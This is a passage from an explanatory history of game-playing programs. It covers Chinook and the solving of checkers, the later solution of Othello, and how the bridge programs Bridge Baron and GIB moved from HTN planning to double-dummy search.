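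The team also tried to set the weights automatically, using linear equations, neural networks and genetic algorithms. None of these produced weights as good as those set by hand, although some automatic methods had worked well in Othello and backgammon. Hand tuning was so laborious that the programmers hoped never to do it again. Schaeffer, Hlynka and Jussila (2001) later found in *Temporal Difference Learning Applied to a High-Performance Game-Playing Program* that weights set by temporal-difference learning, which developed from Samuel's method, could compete with weights that had taken people five years to tune. The earlier failures were therefore evidence only against the methods the team had tried.

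### A table for two-for-one shots

About half of Chinook's worst misjudgements came from one tactic, the two-for-one shot. A player lets the opponent capture a man, then makes a double jump and ends up a man ahead. If the search stopped just before a shot, the evaluation function missed it.

The programmers could easily write a rule for one instance of the shot, but a general rule had to consider 28 of the board's 32 squares, and their attempts were full of mistakes. Searching for a shot in every position would have been too slow, because most positions don't contain one. For the 1994 program, they did the searches in advance:

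1. They reduced the information that decides whether a shot works to 8 million possible cases.
2. For each case, a program set up a partial board, with conditions such as a white piece on a certain square, and searched it to see whether the shot worked.
3. The program stored each answer as a single bit, so the whole "tactical table" took up one megabyte.
4. During a game, Chinook worked out which case a position belonged to and looked up the bit. If the shot worked, it searched the position further.

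The extra search was necessary because the opponent might get a strong position in return for the lost man, or have a two-for-one shot too. Simple rules were enough to catch two other tactics that had caused another quarter of the errors. Together, the table and these rules cut major evaluation errors by about 75%.

### Databases and openings

In 1992 Chinook's endgame databases covered every position with up to seven pieces and some with eight. By the 1994 match they held 148 billion positions. Captures remove pieces quickly in checkers, so even a search from early in the game often reached the databases. In most games the program could work out the result, usually a draw, within the first ten moves.

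Some draws are harder for a human opponent to find than others. To identify them, Chinook ran a short search of a drawn position without its databases, estimating roughly which side would seem to be winning. It then scored the draw between about +⅓ and −⅒ of a man, which let it choose a difficult draw over an undecided position with only a tiny advantage. In a practice match in April 1994, Chinook drew nine games and won three against Derek Oldbury, then the official world champion, who had beaten Samuel's program in 1965. Chinook had announced a draw in each of the three games before going on to win.

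The opening was Chinook's biggest weakness in 1992. Before the next match, the team obtained a much larger opening library from Martin Bryant, the author of the rival program Colossus, and had Chinook check each position with a search of at least 19 plies. They corrected several hundred positions, mostly ones in which published analysis had overlooked a draw. Chinook also searched for "cooks", unexpected moves that might catch an opponent unprepared. It flagged more than 2,000, and the team picked fewer than 100 for further study.

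### The matches against Tinsley and Lafferty

Tinsley was a mathematics professor who had dominated checkers since the 1950s. Schaeffer's obituary, *Marion Tinsley* (1996), counted only seven losses in his last 45 years, the sixth and seventh of them to Chinook in 1992. *Solving Large Retrograde Analysis Problems Using a Network of Workstations*, by Lake, Schaeffer and Lu, gave seven losses before that match, and Schaeffer's team later gave three for 1950 to 1991. Five losses before the match is the most likely figure, and Schaeffer repeated it elsewhere. The seven in the paper with Lake and Lu probably includes the two losses to Chinook.

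These were Chinook's main results against Tinsley and Don Lafferty, whom the team considered the second-best human player:

| Year | Event | Opponent | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | US championship | Tinsley | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1990 | Exhibition match | Tinsley | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| 1992 | Title match, London | Tinsley | 2 | 4 | 33 |
| 1994 | US championship | Tinsley | 0 | 0 | 4 |
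| 1994 | Title match, Boston | Tinsley | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1994 | Title defence, Boston | Lafferty | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| 1995 | Title defence, Mississippi | Lafferty | 1 | 0 | 31 |

Chinook came second to Tinsley in the 1990 US championship, which gave it the right to challenge him for the world title. The American and English checkers federations refused to let a computer play for a human title. Tinsley was bored with human opponents, most of whom played for a draw, so he resigned his title and agreed to play Chinook anyway. The federations then created a separate man-machine championship.

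In the first game in London, Chinook was in serious trouble until its search found a draw in the endgame databases. The team later discovered that some of the entries Chinook had relied on were wrong and that it had been lucky not to lose. Tinsley won game 5. In game 8 he chose a move that seemed to simplify a complicated position, but it lost the game. When he resigned, most of the audience thought the two sides were agreeing to a draw. Chinook won again in game 14 and took the lead in the match.

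In game 18 Chinook stopped responding in a drawn position. Tinsley and the organisers agreed to let it continue on a backup machine, but the team decided it was more sporting to resign. They never proved what caused the fault.

Tinsley took the lead in game 25. Chinook had found a long series of moves that would let Tinsley win, and it immediately gave up a man to avoid it. As a minimax program, it assumed Tinsley would find the series too. Schaeffer thought a different move would at least have made Tinsley show that he had seen the win.

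With four games left and Chinook one behind, the team changed its settings to discourage exchanges and produce more complicated positions. In game 39, Chinook passed over a line it had calculated as a draw, chose another that it scored a hundredth of a man higher, and lost. One of Tinsley's four wins was a forfeit. One of the 33 draws was never played; the two sides agreed to count it as a draw after a display fault ended the previous game. Schaeffer had no doubt that the better player had won.

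Only game 2 of the 1994 rematch gave either side a real chance to win, and Tinsley had to find the one move that avoided a loss. After six draws he resigned the match and the title because of his health. Doctors diagnosed cancer the following week, and he died in April 1995.

The organisers flew Lafferty in to challenge Chinook, and the match was a tie. Chinook beat him in a second match in January 1995, winning one game and drawing the rest. The win came from a cook, a prepared surprise move, which the team had added to the opening library two days before the match. No grandmaster had used the move for more than 50 years. Chinook's analysis suggested that Lafferty might have been losing by his sixth move.

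In 1992 Chinook lost seven of 99 tournament and match games. In 1994 and 1995 it lost only one of 196 games against masters, grandmasters and other programs. It had clearly improved, but these results don't show whether it had become better than Tinsley. The two played only ten games in 1994, all of them draws.

### What it means to solve a game

A program can be almost unbeatable without being perfect. In 1994 the Dutch researcher Victor Allis defined three levels of solving a game:

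| Level | What people know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-weakly solved | The result of perfect play from the start | Hex on large boards: the first player wins, but nobody knows how |
| Weakly solved | The result, and a strategy that achieves it from the start | Connect Four |
| Strongly solved | A perfect strategy for every possible position | Awari, an African board game |

The strategies have to run on a reasonable amount of computing power. Otherwise chess would already count as solved, because minimax could in principle search the whole game tree.

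Schaeffer's team wanted to solve checkers weakly. A strong solution would need the result of all 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and storing them would take about a million terabytes even with excellent compression. A weak solution can leave out most positions because the program needs only one good move in each position for the side whose result it is proving, as in alpha-beta's best case. Schaeffer and Lake estimated in 1996 that at most about 10¹⁸ positions could come up in sensible play. The smallest possible proof might need only the square root of that number, 10⁹, but the team would have to find out which positions those were.

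### Working backwards from the end

The team built the endgame databases by retrograde analysis, which starts with finished games and works backwards. Lake and colleagues described how a program solves all positions with a certain number of pieces once it has solved those with fewer:

1. It marks every position as unknown.
2. It solves the positions in which the player to move can capture. Captures are compulsory and leave fewer pieces, so the program looks up the results in the smaller databases and takes the best.
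3. It goes through the other positions. If any move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, the position is a win. If every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, it is a loss.
4. It repeats step 3, since each new result may settle other positions, until nothing changes.
5. It marks the remaining positions as draws, because neither player can force a win.

The databases were too large to compute at once, so the team divided them into slices. Men cannot move backwards and kings never turn back into men, so a program could solve the positions in which the most advanced man was one step from becoming a king, then those in which it was two steps away, and so on. The largest slice still contained 171 billion positions.

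To save space, the team stored only whether each position was a win, loss or draw. They also left out positions with a capture or a threatened capture, about three-quarters of the total, because a short search could work out their results. The program then replaced long runs of identical results with their lengths. The finished databases covered all 39 trillion positions with up to ten pieces and filled 237 gigabytes, an average of 154 positions per byte.

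The team worked from 1989 to 1996 to complete the databases for up to eight pieces. *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases* (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, 2004) gives the completion date as 1993, but Chinook still had only some of the eight-piece positions in its 1994 matches. The project stopped after 1996 and resumed in 2001. Computers had improved so much by then that the team repeated the seven years of work in a month. They completed the ten-piece databases in 2005.

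Because the databases don't record how long a win takes, a program could identify a position as winning without being able to determine which moves made progress. Some wins are extremely long. Ed Gilbert, who wrote the checkers program KingsRow, found an ending with five kings against three kings and two men that takes 279 plies to win.

### Working forwards from the start

The databases cover the end of the game, and the team used a forward search to connect them to the starting position. A program called the proof-tree manager stored the unfinished proof and chose which positions to work on next. Other programs, called solvers, ran on about 50 computers and tried to find the results of those positions.

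The manager used proof-number search, which tests a yes-or-no claim such as "White can win". It gives each position a proof number, the fewest unsettled positions that would have to be settled in the claim's favor to prove it. When White is to move, the proof number is the lowest among the positions White can reach, because one winning move is enough. When Black is to move, it is the sum of the proof numbers of the positions Black can reach, because White must be able to win after every Black move.

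Suppose White can play move A, which forces Black to make one particular capture, or move B, which leaves Black eight replies. Each unexamined position counts as 1, so A has a proof number of 1 and B has a proof number of 8. The program examines A first. If A turns out to be complicated and its number rises above 8, the program switches to B. It also calculates a disproof number, which measures how much work it would take to show that the claim is false.

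In early tests, Schaeffer and Lake found that alpha-beta usually solved positions much faster than proof-number search. Apart from captures, most checkers positions have a similar number of legal moves, so the proof numbers give little guidance. Occasionally, though, proof-number search was faster by an enormous margin. The team therefore used two solvers:

1. Chinook searched the position with alpha-beta, usually for about 15 seconds and to a depth of 17–23 plies. This produced an estimate and sometimes a proven win or loss.
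2. If Chinook had not proved a result, a version of proof-number search that needs less memory ran for 100 seconds. It could prove the exact result or a limit, such as "at least a draw".

Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues explained in *Solving Checkers* that the manager initially treated any advantage larger than 1.25 men as a likely win, instead of requiring a proven result for every position. It completed an outline of the proof on that basis, then raised the threshold slightly and tried again, until it had replaced every likely result with a proven one. The team also gave it a line of play that experts considered best for both sides, because without one it spent much time on irrelevant moves.

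Most of the work went into positions that any expert would have considered decided. The losing side could give away men to delay reaching the databases, much as chess programs give away pieces because of the horizon effect. The proof had to include a reply to every one of these hopeless moves, which a program could ignore if it were only estimating a position's value.

The proof counted a repeated position as a draw, so a position's result could depend on the moves that had led to it. Such a result might be wrong in another line of play, so the manager did not store it.

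### Nineteen openings

There are about 300 ways to play the first three plies of checkers. The team had to solve only 19 of them to find the value of the starting position. More than 100 of the others were duplicates, and alpha-beta showed that the rest could not change the result. Black moves first and has seven possible moves, written here with the numbers of the squares the man leaves and enters:

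| Black's first move | What the team proved | Openings solved |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 | It leads to a draw | 7 |
| 9–14, 10–14, 10–15, 11–15 or 11–16 | White has a reply that at least draws | 5, one for each move |
| 12–16 | White has a reply that at least draws | 7 |

After 9–13, one White reply holds Black to a draw, and Black can get at least a draw against the other six. Black can therefore force at least a draw from the start, and the other two rows show that no first move lets Black force a win.

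The compulsory capture rule kept the number of openings small. For each of the five moves in the second row, White can offer a man that Black has to take, which leaves only one continuation to solve. White can do the same after 12–16, but experts thought this was winning for Black, so the team chose another White reply and solved all seven of Black's answers to it. The team proved that seven of the 19 openings are draws. In 11 others they proved only that Black cannot win, and Black loses the last one. IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers, Solved!* (2007) incorrectly reported that all 19 are draws.

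The manager's stored proof contained about 10⁷ positions, and the solvers searched about 10⁷ more for each, for a total of about 10¹⁴, or one for every five million possible positions. The number of different positions was smaller because the solvers reached some more than once. The team calculated that alpha-beta alone would have needed to search about 10²¹ positions, even with perfect move ordering and other generous assumptions. The databases removed much of this work because the search could stop as soon as a line reached ten pieces.

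The proof gives a program a way to draw against any opponent, with either colour. It does not always show how to win if the opponent makes a mistake.

### Could the proof be wrong?

An error in one database can spread to the larger ones that depend on it. Lake and colleagues used a program to check each finished database for consistency, and they considered the chance of a remaining error "extremely remote". In October 2001 Gil Dodgen and Ed Trice computed the eight-piece databases independently and got different results for some seven-piece positions. Chinook's databases were wrong in a few thousand cases. The errors had passed all the team's tests because wrong results can still be consistent with each other. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the best check was for someone else to repeat the calculation.

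Hardware also caused errors. While building the larger databases, the team dealt with a faulty processor, bad memory and a disk crash, and at least once a month, copying a file between computers corrupted it. They added checks that detected damaged files, and these also exposed a subtle programming mistake. By 2005 Gilbert had independently confirmed the nine-piece databases and 30% of the ten-piece ones. According to the online discussion *Checkers Is Strongly-Solved for 8-pieces*, he finished his own ten-piece set that July.

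The team first tested the forward search on the White Doctor, the opening in which Chinook had lost game 39 to Tinsley. In August 2004 they thought they had solved it, but an inspection showed that the proof left out some positions in which one side was seven or more men ahead. The corrected proof, completed in January 2005, showed that Black can draw by giving up a man early, as experts had long believed. It did not contradict any of the 428 positions that a standard book gave for the opening. A second solver confirmed many of the results, though it came from the same project.

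Schaeffer's team argued that a wrong result 40 plies into the game would almost certainly not change the overall result, because it would have to affect the value at every ply back to the start. This is a good argument for isolated errors, such as a memory fault, but a weaker one for a programming mistake that affects many positions in the same way. The independently computed databases are therefore stronger evidence that the proof is correct.

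### What people have solved since

Takizawa (2023) proved in *Othello is Solved* that Othello is also a draw. Othello has about 10²⁸ possible positions. Players add pieces and never remove them, so the game does not narrow to a small set of endings that a database could cover. Takizawa first chose 2,587 positions with 50 empty squares whose predicted results, if correct, would together prove a draw. He confirmed those results by solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, using a modified version of the alpha-beta program Edax. He searched 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in total, about 15,000 times as many as the forward search in checkers.

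As in checkers, much of the work went into positions where one side was clearly ahead. Takizawa used error-correcting memory and published his programs and data so others could repeat the calculations. He found a weak solution, which means his program never loses but may not take advantage of an opponent's blunder.

Schaeffer and Lake had proposed a level beyond strong solving, in which a program also chooses the moves most likely to make a fallible opponent err. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes such a program for nine men's morris, an old board game that researchers had already solved. Like Chinook, the program distinguishes between draws, and it aims for those that are difficult to hold. Once it could steer the game towards one type of ending, its opponents almost always made a mistake and lost.

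Chess has roughly the square of the number of positions in checkers. Takizawa suggested that chess might be the next major game to be weakly solved, but thought this might take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

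## How did a planning program win the computer bridge championship in 1997?

In the summer of 1997, less than three months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a program called Bridge Baron won the first official world championship for bridge programs. As declarer, it combined standard bridge tactics into plans instead of trying every legal card. The win drew attention to the method, but a test its developers had run in February 1997 is better evidence that the planning worked.

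### How bridge works

Four players, North, East, South and West, form two partnerships, North–South against East–West. Each player holds 13 cards and hides them from the others. In each trick, the players take turns playing one card. They must follow suit, playing the suit of the first card if they can. The highest card of that suit wins the trick unless someone plays a trump, a card from a suit that beats the other three. The winner plays first in the next trick.

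Before play begins, the players bid for the right to choose the trump suit. In each bid, a player names a suit or "no-trump" and promises to take six tricks plus the number bid, so a bid of three no-trump is a promise to take nine tricks. The highest bid becomes the contract. On the side that wins the bidding, the player who first named the contract's suit (or no-trump) becomes declarer. The player to declarer's left leads a card. Declarer's partner, the dummy, then lays their cards face up for declarer to play. The other two players, the defenders, try to stop declarer from taking the promised number of tricks.

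One common tactic is the finesse, which can win a trick with a card that is not the highest. Suppose West is the dummy and has the ace and 2 of spades, while East, the declarer, has the king, jack, 7 and 4. The defenders have the queen and six lower spades. Declarer leads the 2 from dummy, North plays a low spade and declarer plays the jack. If North has the queen, the jack wins. If South has it, South takes the trick with it. With no other information, the finesse works about half the time.

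### Too many cards to search

The first lead reveals one of the 26 cards hidden from declarer, leaving 5,200,300 ways for the defenders to hold the other 25. Smith, Nau and Throop (1996), in *A Planning Approach to Declarer Play in Contract Bridge*, used this number to calculate the size of the largest possible game tree:

5,200,300 × (13!)⁴ / 13 ≈ 6 × 10⁴⁴ end positions.

The term (13!)⁴ counts the orders in which four players could play 13 cards each, and dividing by 13 accounts for the lead one defender has already made. The figure was later lowered slightly, to 5.6 × 10⁴⁴. The average tree has far fewer end positions, about 2.3 × 10²⁴, because players usually have to follow suit. Even so, a machine that examined 126 million positions a second, Deep Blue's average against Kasparov, would need nearly 600 million years to search it.

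A program called Alpha Bridge used ordinary search, guessing where the hidden cards were and looking ahead 20 plies, or only five tricks. It finished last at the 1992 Computer Olympiad. Most commercial programs relied on hand-written rules that matched patterns in the cards, with little lookahead. Tom Throop's company, Great Game Products, sold one of the best of these, Bridge Baron, but Throop was finding it increasingly hard to improve.

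### Breaking a task into smaller ones

Throop worked with Stephen Smith, a graduate student at the University of Maryland, and Dana Nau, who had discovered search pathology. They adapted hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, which Earl Sacerdoti and Austin Tate had developed in the 1970s. Each stored method gives a way to divide one kind of task into smaller ones and the conditions under which it applies. The planner keeps dividing tasks until it can do all the remaining ones directly.

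Nau, Smith and Erol (1998), in *Control Strategies in HTN Planning*, gave the example of a trip from the University of Maryland to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT):

1. The planner has two methods for travelling, by air for long distances and by taxi for short ones. This trip is long, so only the air method applies.
2. The air method divides the trip into four tasks: buy a ticket, travel to the local airport, fly to Boston and travel from the airport there to MIT.
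3. The journeys to and from the airports are short, so the planner uses the taxi method for both. Each becomes three steps: get a taxi, ride in it and pay the driver.

The finished plan has eight steps. In a harder problem, several methods might apply to the same task, or one part of the plan might interfere with another, for example if the taxi arrived after the plane had left. The planner then goes back and tries a different method.

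### Adding opponents and hidden cards

A traveller does not have to deal with two opponents whose cards are hidden. Smith's bridge planner, Tignum 2, therefore needed methods that included the defenders' moves as well as declarer's. (He had abandoned an earlier version, Tignum, in 1993 after writing 9,000 lines of code.) The method for a finesse begins by leading a low card. In the spade example, it then divides North's possible replies into three cases:

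| North plays | What declarer learns | Declarer's card |
|---|---|---|
| A low spade | Either defender may have the queen | Jack |
| The queen | North probably has no other spade | King, which makes the jack a sure winner later |
| Another suit | North has no spades, so South has the queen | King |

Tignum 2 kept a list of what declarer knew for certain about the cards, and it estimated probabilities for the rest. To examine one of North's replies, it assumed North held the necessary card. It treated the six low spades as a single reply because the plan was the same whichever one North played.

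The program built a game tree by applying every method that suited the current situation, then doing the same in each situation that resulted. The number of branches depended on how many tactics were available, not on how many cards a player could legally play. Once declarer had started a tactic, often only one card would continue it. Smith, Nau and Throop (1998), in *Success in Spades*, compared the size of the trees:

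| End positions | Every possible card | Tignum 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average deal | About 2.3 × 10²⁴ | About 26,000 |
| Worst case | About 5.6 × 10⁴⁴ | About 305,000 |

These trees were small enough to search to the end of the hand, where the program could use the actual bridge score instead of an estimate.

Tignum 2 was still a selective program in Shannon's sense, so it could miss a good card that fitted none of its methods. Smith and Nau had studied this kind of selection in 1994 and found that it worked best when the moves available in a position tended to have similar values. They wrote the program partly because they believed this was true of bridge.

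### Planning in the order of play

Many planners choose the most important step first, even if it comes late in the plan. Someone flying abroad might pick the flight before deciding how to get to the airport, since the flight rules out many other choices. Tignum 2 instead planned cards in the order they would be played. *Total-Order Multi-Agent Task-Network Planning for Contract Bridge* (Smith, Nau and Throop, 1996) explains that otherwise, when planning a given trick, the program would not have known which cards the defenders had already played, making it almost impossible to estimate who held the remaining cards.

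Planning in order also made the methods easier to write. Because the program always had a record of which cards declarer had left, a short piece of ordinary code could check whether any of 19 kinds of finesse was possible. The 1998 version recognised 26.

The disadvantage is that such a planner cannot mix the steps of two tasks. Nau and colleagues illustrated this with a person who wants to watch a film and eat popcorn. Watching the film means buying a ticket and then finding a seat. The popcorn stand is inside the cinema, so the person must buy the popcorn after the ticket but before sitting down. A planner that has to complete one task before starting the other cannot find this plan. Smith and his colleagues thought bridge seldom required decisions out of order. They found the same in manufacturing, where they used some of the same code.

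### To finesse or not

Suppose East has bid three no-trump in the spade example and dummy is about to lead to the third trick. Declarer scores 600 points for taking exactly nine tricks and 630 for ten, but loses 100 for only eight. Tignum 2 compares the finesse with "cashing out", playing all the cards that are certain to win.

If North plays a low spade, declarer plays the jack. The finesse then has an even chance of working, so its value is

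0.5 × 630 + 0.5 × (−100) = 265.

The program combines this with North's other two replies:

| North plays | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A low spade | 0.9844 | 265 |
| The queen | 0.0078 | 630 |
| Another suit | 0.0078 | 600 |

The weighted average is 0.9844 × 265 + 0.0078 × 630 + 0.0078 × 600 = 270.46. Cashing out is worth 600, so Tignum 2 plays the ace. (The first paper and the slides in Nau (2012), *Planning in the Game of Bridge*, have 0.9854 and 270.73, but those probabilities add up to more than 1.)

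The two small probabilities come from treating each of the seven missing spades as a coin toss. The chance that all seven go to South is 1/2⁷, or 0.0078, and the chance that North gets only the queen is the same. A correct count of the possible deals, with 11 cards left in each defender's hand, gives about 0.002 and 0.004. This correction lowers the value of the finesse by only three points. The decision depends much more on the scores. A successful finesse scores 30 points more than cashing out and a failed one scores 700 less, so declarer would need to be about 96% sure that it would work.

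Tignum 2 picks the highest value when declarer chooses a card, as minimax does. For the defenders it uses an average, because they cannot play a damaging card they do not have. In a second example from *Success in Spades*, the contract is four spades and declarer is considering a finesse in hearts. The finesse gains 620 points if it works and loses 200 if it fails, for an average of 210. Cashing out is certain to lose 100, so Tignum 2 takes the finesse. A minimax program that assumed the worst about the hidden cards would value the finesse at −200 and cash out instead.

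The program followed its plan until the plan ran out or a defender did something unexpected, then made a new one. Smith and colleagues described a deal in which declarer needed eight tricks at no-trump. Tignum 2 first tried to force out the defenders' high hearts so that its own lower ones would win. On the fourth trick, North had no hearts left, so South had too many for the plan to succeed. Tignum 2 turned to spades, took a finesse that was by then certain to work, and made its eight tricks. With the same cards, the older Bridge Baron continued with hearts until South won a trick and took four more in diamonds, which left Bridge Baron one trick short.

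### A test of declarer play

In February 1997, Smith and his colleagues compared Tignum 2 with the existing Bridge Baron on 1,000 random deals. Two teams played each deal twice, swapping hands the second time so that neither benefited from better cards. The team with the higher total score won the deal. Both teams used Bridge Baron's routines for bidding and defence, so they differed only in declarer play.

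Tignum 2 won 250 deals, lost 191 and tied 559. If the two declarers had been equally good, the difference between wins and losses would have had a standard deviation of √441 = 21. The actual difference was 59, nearly three times as large, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

Tignum 2 had also come out ahead in two earlier tests. It won by 1,394 to 1,302, with 2,304 ties, on 5,000 no-trump deals, and by 254 to 202, with 544 ties, on deals of all kinds. (The paper on the second test puts the number of deals at 5,000, but the results add up to 1,000.)

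The February test is good evidence that planning improved Bridge Baron's declarer play, but the improvement was modest. Counting each tie as half a win, Tignum 2 scored 53%. The scoring ignored the size of each win, so one extra trick could count as much as making a contract that the other team had failed to make. Ginsberg estimated from the 1996 results that the planner added about a third of an international match point (IMP, the unit in which bridge teams compare their scores) per deal. He put the gap between an average club player and an expert at about 1.5 IMPs per deal. The February test used only Bridge Baron's own defence, so it did not show how the planner would do against stronger defenders.

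### The 1997 championship

The American Contract Bridge League held the championship in Albuquerque from July 28 to August 1. Levy (1997), in *1997 Baron Barclay World Computer Bridge Championship*, described the event, which he had organised. Two other programs withdrew from the main contest because they could not play without looking at the hidden cards. The remaining five began with a qualifying round against human pairs:

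| Program | Country | Qualifying score (IMPs) | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Plus | Germany | +39.74 | 2 |
| MicroBridge 8 | Japan | +18.00 | 3 |
| Bridge Baron | United States | +7.89 | 1 |
| Meadowlark | United States | −64.00 | 4 |
| GIB | United States | −68.89 | 5 |

Bridge Baron qualified third, taking the last semifinal place. Q-Plus went straight to the final, while Bridge Baron beat MicroBridge 8 by 60 IMPs over 22 deals (24 according to Levy). The final against Q-Plus lasted 32 deals. The programs were tied with three deals left, and Bridge Baron gained 22 IMPs on those to win.

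A final this short could easily have gone the other way. According to Ginsberg, the result of a single deal between two roughly equal pairs has a standard deviation of about 5.5 IMPs. Over 32 deals, the standard deviation is 5.5 × √32, or about 31 IMPs, so a team no better than its opponent would win by 22 or more about a quarter of the time. The semifinal is stronger evidence, since a lead of 60 IMPs would happen by luck only around 1% of the time. But the opponent in that match was MicroBridge 8, which had done much worse than Q-Plus in the qualifying round.

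The planner's contribution is also hard to estimate. The Bridge Baron entry was a pre-release copy of version 8, which used Tignum 2 only when it was declarer and older routines for all bidding and defending. (Levy lists the entry as Bridge Baron 7, probably because version 8 was not yet on sale.) At a third of an IMP per deal, the planner would have added about 11 IMPs in the final, half the winning margin, and about 7 of the 60 in the semifinal.

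Bridge Baron had also won at least four computer championships before it had a planner. These events were smaller, and Jack Bridge's *History of the Championship* describes contests with only three or four programs and matches of 12 to 16 deals. Still, the wins show that Bridge Baron could beat other programs without planning.

Version 8 went on sale in October 1997, and more than 1,000 people bought it by the end of the year. It let users choose between the planner and the old declarer routines. The reviewer Jim Loy found its card play noticeably stronger and called it the best program on the market. The program was still far from expert level, and Smith and colleagues acknowledged the best players at many local clubs could beat any bridge program of the time.

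To improve the planner, people had to write more bridge knowledge into it. Version 8 had 91 kinds of task and at least 400 methods, all written by hand. It had no methods for squeezes, which force a defender to throw away a card they need, or for endplays, which force a defender to lead a suit that helps declarer. Smith and his colleagues had left these out because they are fairly rare, though the program sometimes played one by accident when its other methods combined in the right way.

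## Why did bridge programs then turn from planning to search?

Matthew Ginsberg, a computer scientist at the University of Oregon, wrote a program called GIB. It generated possible layouts of the hidden cards, searched for the best play in each, and combined the results. Unlike Bridge Baron's planner, it had no list of tactics for playing cards. GIB came last in the qualifying round of the 1997 championship, then won the next two.

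### Dealing the hidden cards at random

Players call bridge "double dummy" when all four hands lie face up, which makes it a game of perfect information. GIB chose each card in three steps:

1. It dealt the hidden cards at random, usually 50 times, in ways that fitted the bidding and the cards already played.
2. For each deal, it tried every card it could play and worked out double dummy how the hand would end.
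3. It added up each card's scores over all the deals and played the card with the highest total.

The chess master David Levy suggested this method in 1989, but Ginsberg was the first to use it in a strong program.

To make the deals fit the bidding, GIB checked whether its own bidding rules would have produced the same bids with those hands. Running the same kind of check on every card already played would have taken too long, so GIB gave some deals more weight than others. Suppose West is as likely as not to have a certain king, and a player who has it ought to play it in 80% of the deals. A good player with the king would play a different card in only 20% of them, so if West plays a different card, the odds are 5 to 1 that West does not have the king. (Ginsberg gives 4 to 1.) Deals in which West has it therefore count for less.

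### Solving a deal in a second

This method is practical only if the program can solve each deal quickly. Alpha-beta with an ordinary transposition table was generally unable to solve a full deal of 52 cards. Ginsberg's solution, partition search, stores the result of a whole set of positions at once. He explained it with tic-tac-toe. In these diagrams, a dot is an empty square and a question mark is a square whose contents don't matter:

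```
Position      Set 1        Set 2        Set 3
X X .         X X X        X X .        X ? ?
O . .         ? ? ?        ? ? ?        ? . ?
O . X         ? ? ?        ? ? ?        ? ? X
O to move     X has won    X to move    X to move
```

O has four possible moves in the first position, all of which lose, and alpha-beta has to analyse each one separately. Partition search might begin with O's move to the centre, after which X completes the top row. The other six squares did not affect the win, so the program stores set 1, which covers about 3⁶ = 729 arrangements. It also stores set 2, because X wins from any position in that set when it is X's turn, unless O has already won.

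Two of O's other moves, to the middle right and the bottom middle, lead to positions in set 2, so the program looks up the result. Only the move to the top right corner needs a new analysis, which shows that X wins on the diagonal and gives set 3. Since all of O's moves lose, the program can store the original position as a set in which the contents of the two squares on the left don't matter.

Bridge suits this method because the exact ranks of low cards often make no difference. Bridge writers commonly print them all as "x". If a search shows that only the ace, king and queen of spades win tricks by their rank, the stored result also holds for deals in which the players have swapped lower spades. The program proves this for the particular deal by searching, without relying on a rule of thumb about low cards.

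Ginsberg tested partition search on 1,000 random deals with 12 to 48 cards. Where ordinary search examined x positions, partition search examined about 1.57x^0.76, so a search of a million positions shrank to about 57,000. This effectively reduces the branching factor from b to b^0.76, in addition to alpha-beta's own reduction, which is from b to b^0.75 when the moves are in random order. Solving a full deal required examining 18,000 positions on average, which took about a second. The planner Tignum 2 built larger trees, but GIB had to solve dozens of deals to choose one card.

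Programmers still use the idea. *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) used a fast double-dummy solver by Bo Haglund that includes partition search. In 2025, *Set-Based Retrograde Analysis* combined sets of positions with the backward calculation used for the checkers databases to precompute the results of deals with 28 cards left.

### How well GIB played

Ginsberg tested GIB as declarer on Bridge Master, a commercial collection of 180 problem deals. When the player makes a mistake, Bridge Master moves the defenders' cards if necessary so that the contract fails. GIB solved 100 of the problems and Bridge Baron 6 solved 33, although Bridge Baron's figures for each level of difficulty add up to only 31. Version 6 did not contain the HTN planner, so this did not test search against planning. GIB also had information from the bidding, which Ginsberg could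 not enter into Bridge Baron, but this mattered on only a few deals.

In 1998 GIB competed in France against 34 of the world's best card players on twelve harder problems of the same kind. It led at the halfway point and finished twelfth. GIB took about ten minutes per deal, while the human players had up to 90.

These contests tested only declarer play. In complete games against people, GIB's results were less impressive. It lost a 14-deal exhibition match to the world champions Zia Mahmood and Michael Rosenberg by only 6.4 IMPs, but luck typically accounts for about 21 IMPs over that many deals, and Ginsberg thought GIB had been the luckier side. Early versions also played thousands of deals on OKbridge, an internet bridge club, and ranked about average.

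GIB won all its round-robin matches at the 1998 computer bridge championship. It then beat Bridge Baron by 84 IMPs over 48 deals in the semifinal and Q-Plus by 63 IMPs over 64 deals in the final. In *The Baron Barclay/OKbridge World Computer Bridge Championships II*, the organiser, Levy, called GIB the big winner but thought that expert play might still be a few years off. GIB won again in January 2000, when WBridge conceded after 58 deals, trailing by 101 IMPs.

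The 1998 semifinal between GIB and Bridge Baron is the closest thing to a direct match between search and planning. Smith, Nau and Throop wrote that every commercial release of Bridge Baron after the 1997 championship used their planner. GIB gained 1.75 IMPs per deal, about five times Ginsberg's estimate of what planning had added to Bridge Baron. Two equal programs would produce a lead that large only about 1.4% of the time. However, the score also depended on bidding and defence, which the planner did not handle.

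Ginsberg claimed in 2001 that all the other competitive programs had switched to similar search methods for card play. He was probably exaggerating, since Bridge Baron kept its planner, perhaps alongside some search. But *Optimizing αμ* (2021) confirms that the best programs came to use random dealing with a double-dummy solver. The World Computer-Bridge Championship's list of results shows that Bridge Baron reached three more finals, in 2003, 2004 and 2007, and lost them all.

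Search also meant that programmers did not have to describe each tactic. Bridge Baron's planner had no methods for squeezes or endplays, whereas GIB found such endings without code written specifically for them. In one match against Bridge Baron, GIB played an ending that Ginsberg could not find in the bridge literature, and gained 12 IMPs.

### A guess the program expects to get right

In 1998, Ian Frank and David Basin analysed a flaw in random dealing. The double-dummy solver is given all four hands, so the program evaluates each play as if declarer will know where every card is from the next play onwards.

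Ginsberg gave an example with four lines of play. The contract depends on which defender has a certain queen, and each is equally likely to have it. In a typical sample of 50 deals, West has the queen in 25 and East in 25:

| Line | Declarer's play | Wins the program predicts | Wins declarer can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Assume West has the queen | 25 | 25 |
| B | Assume East has the queen | 25 | 25 |
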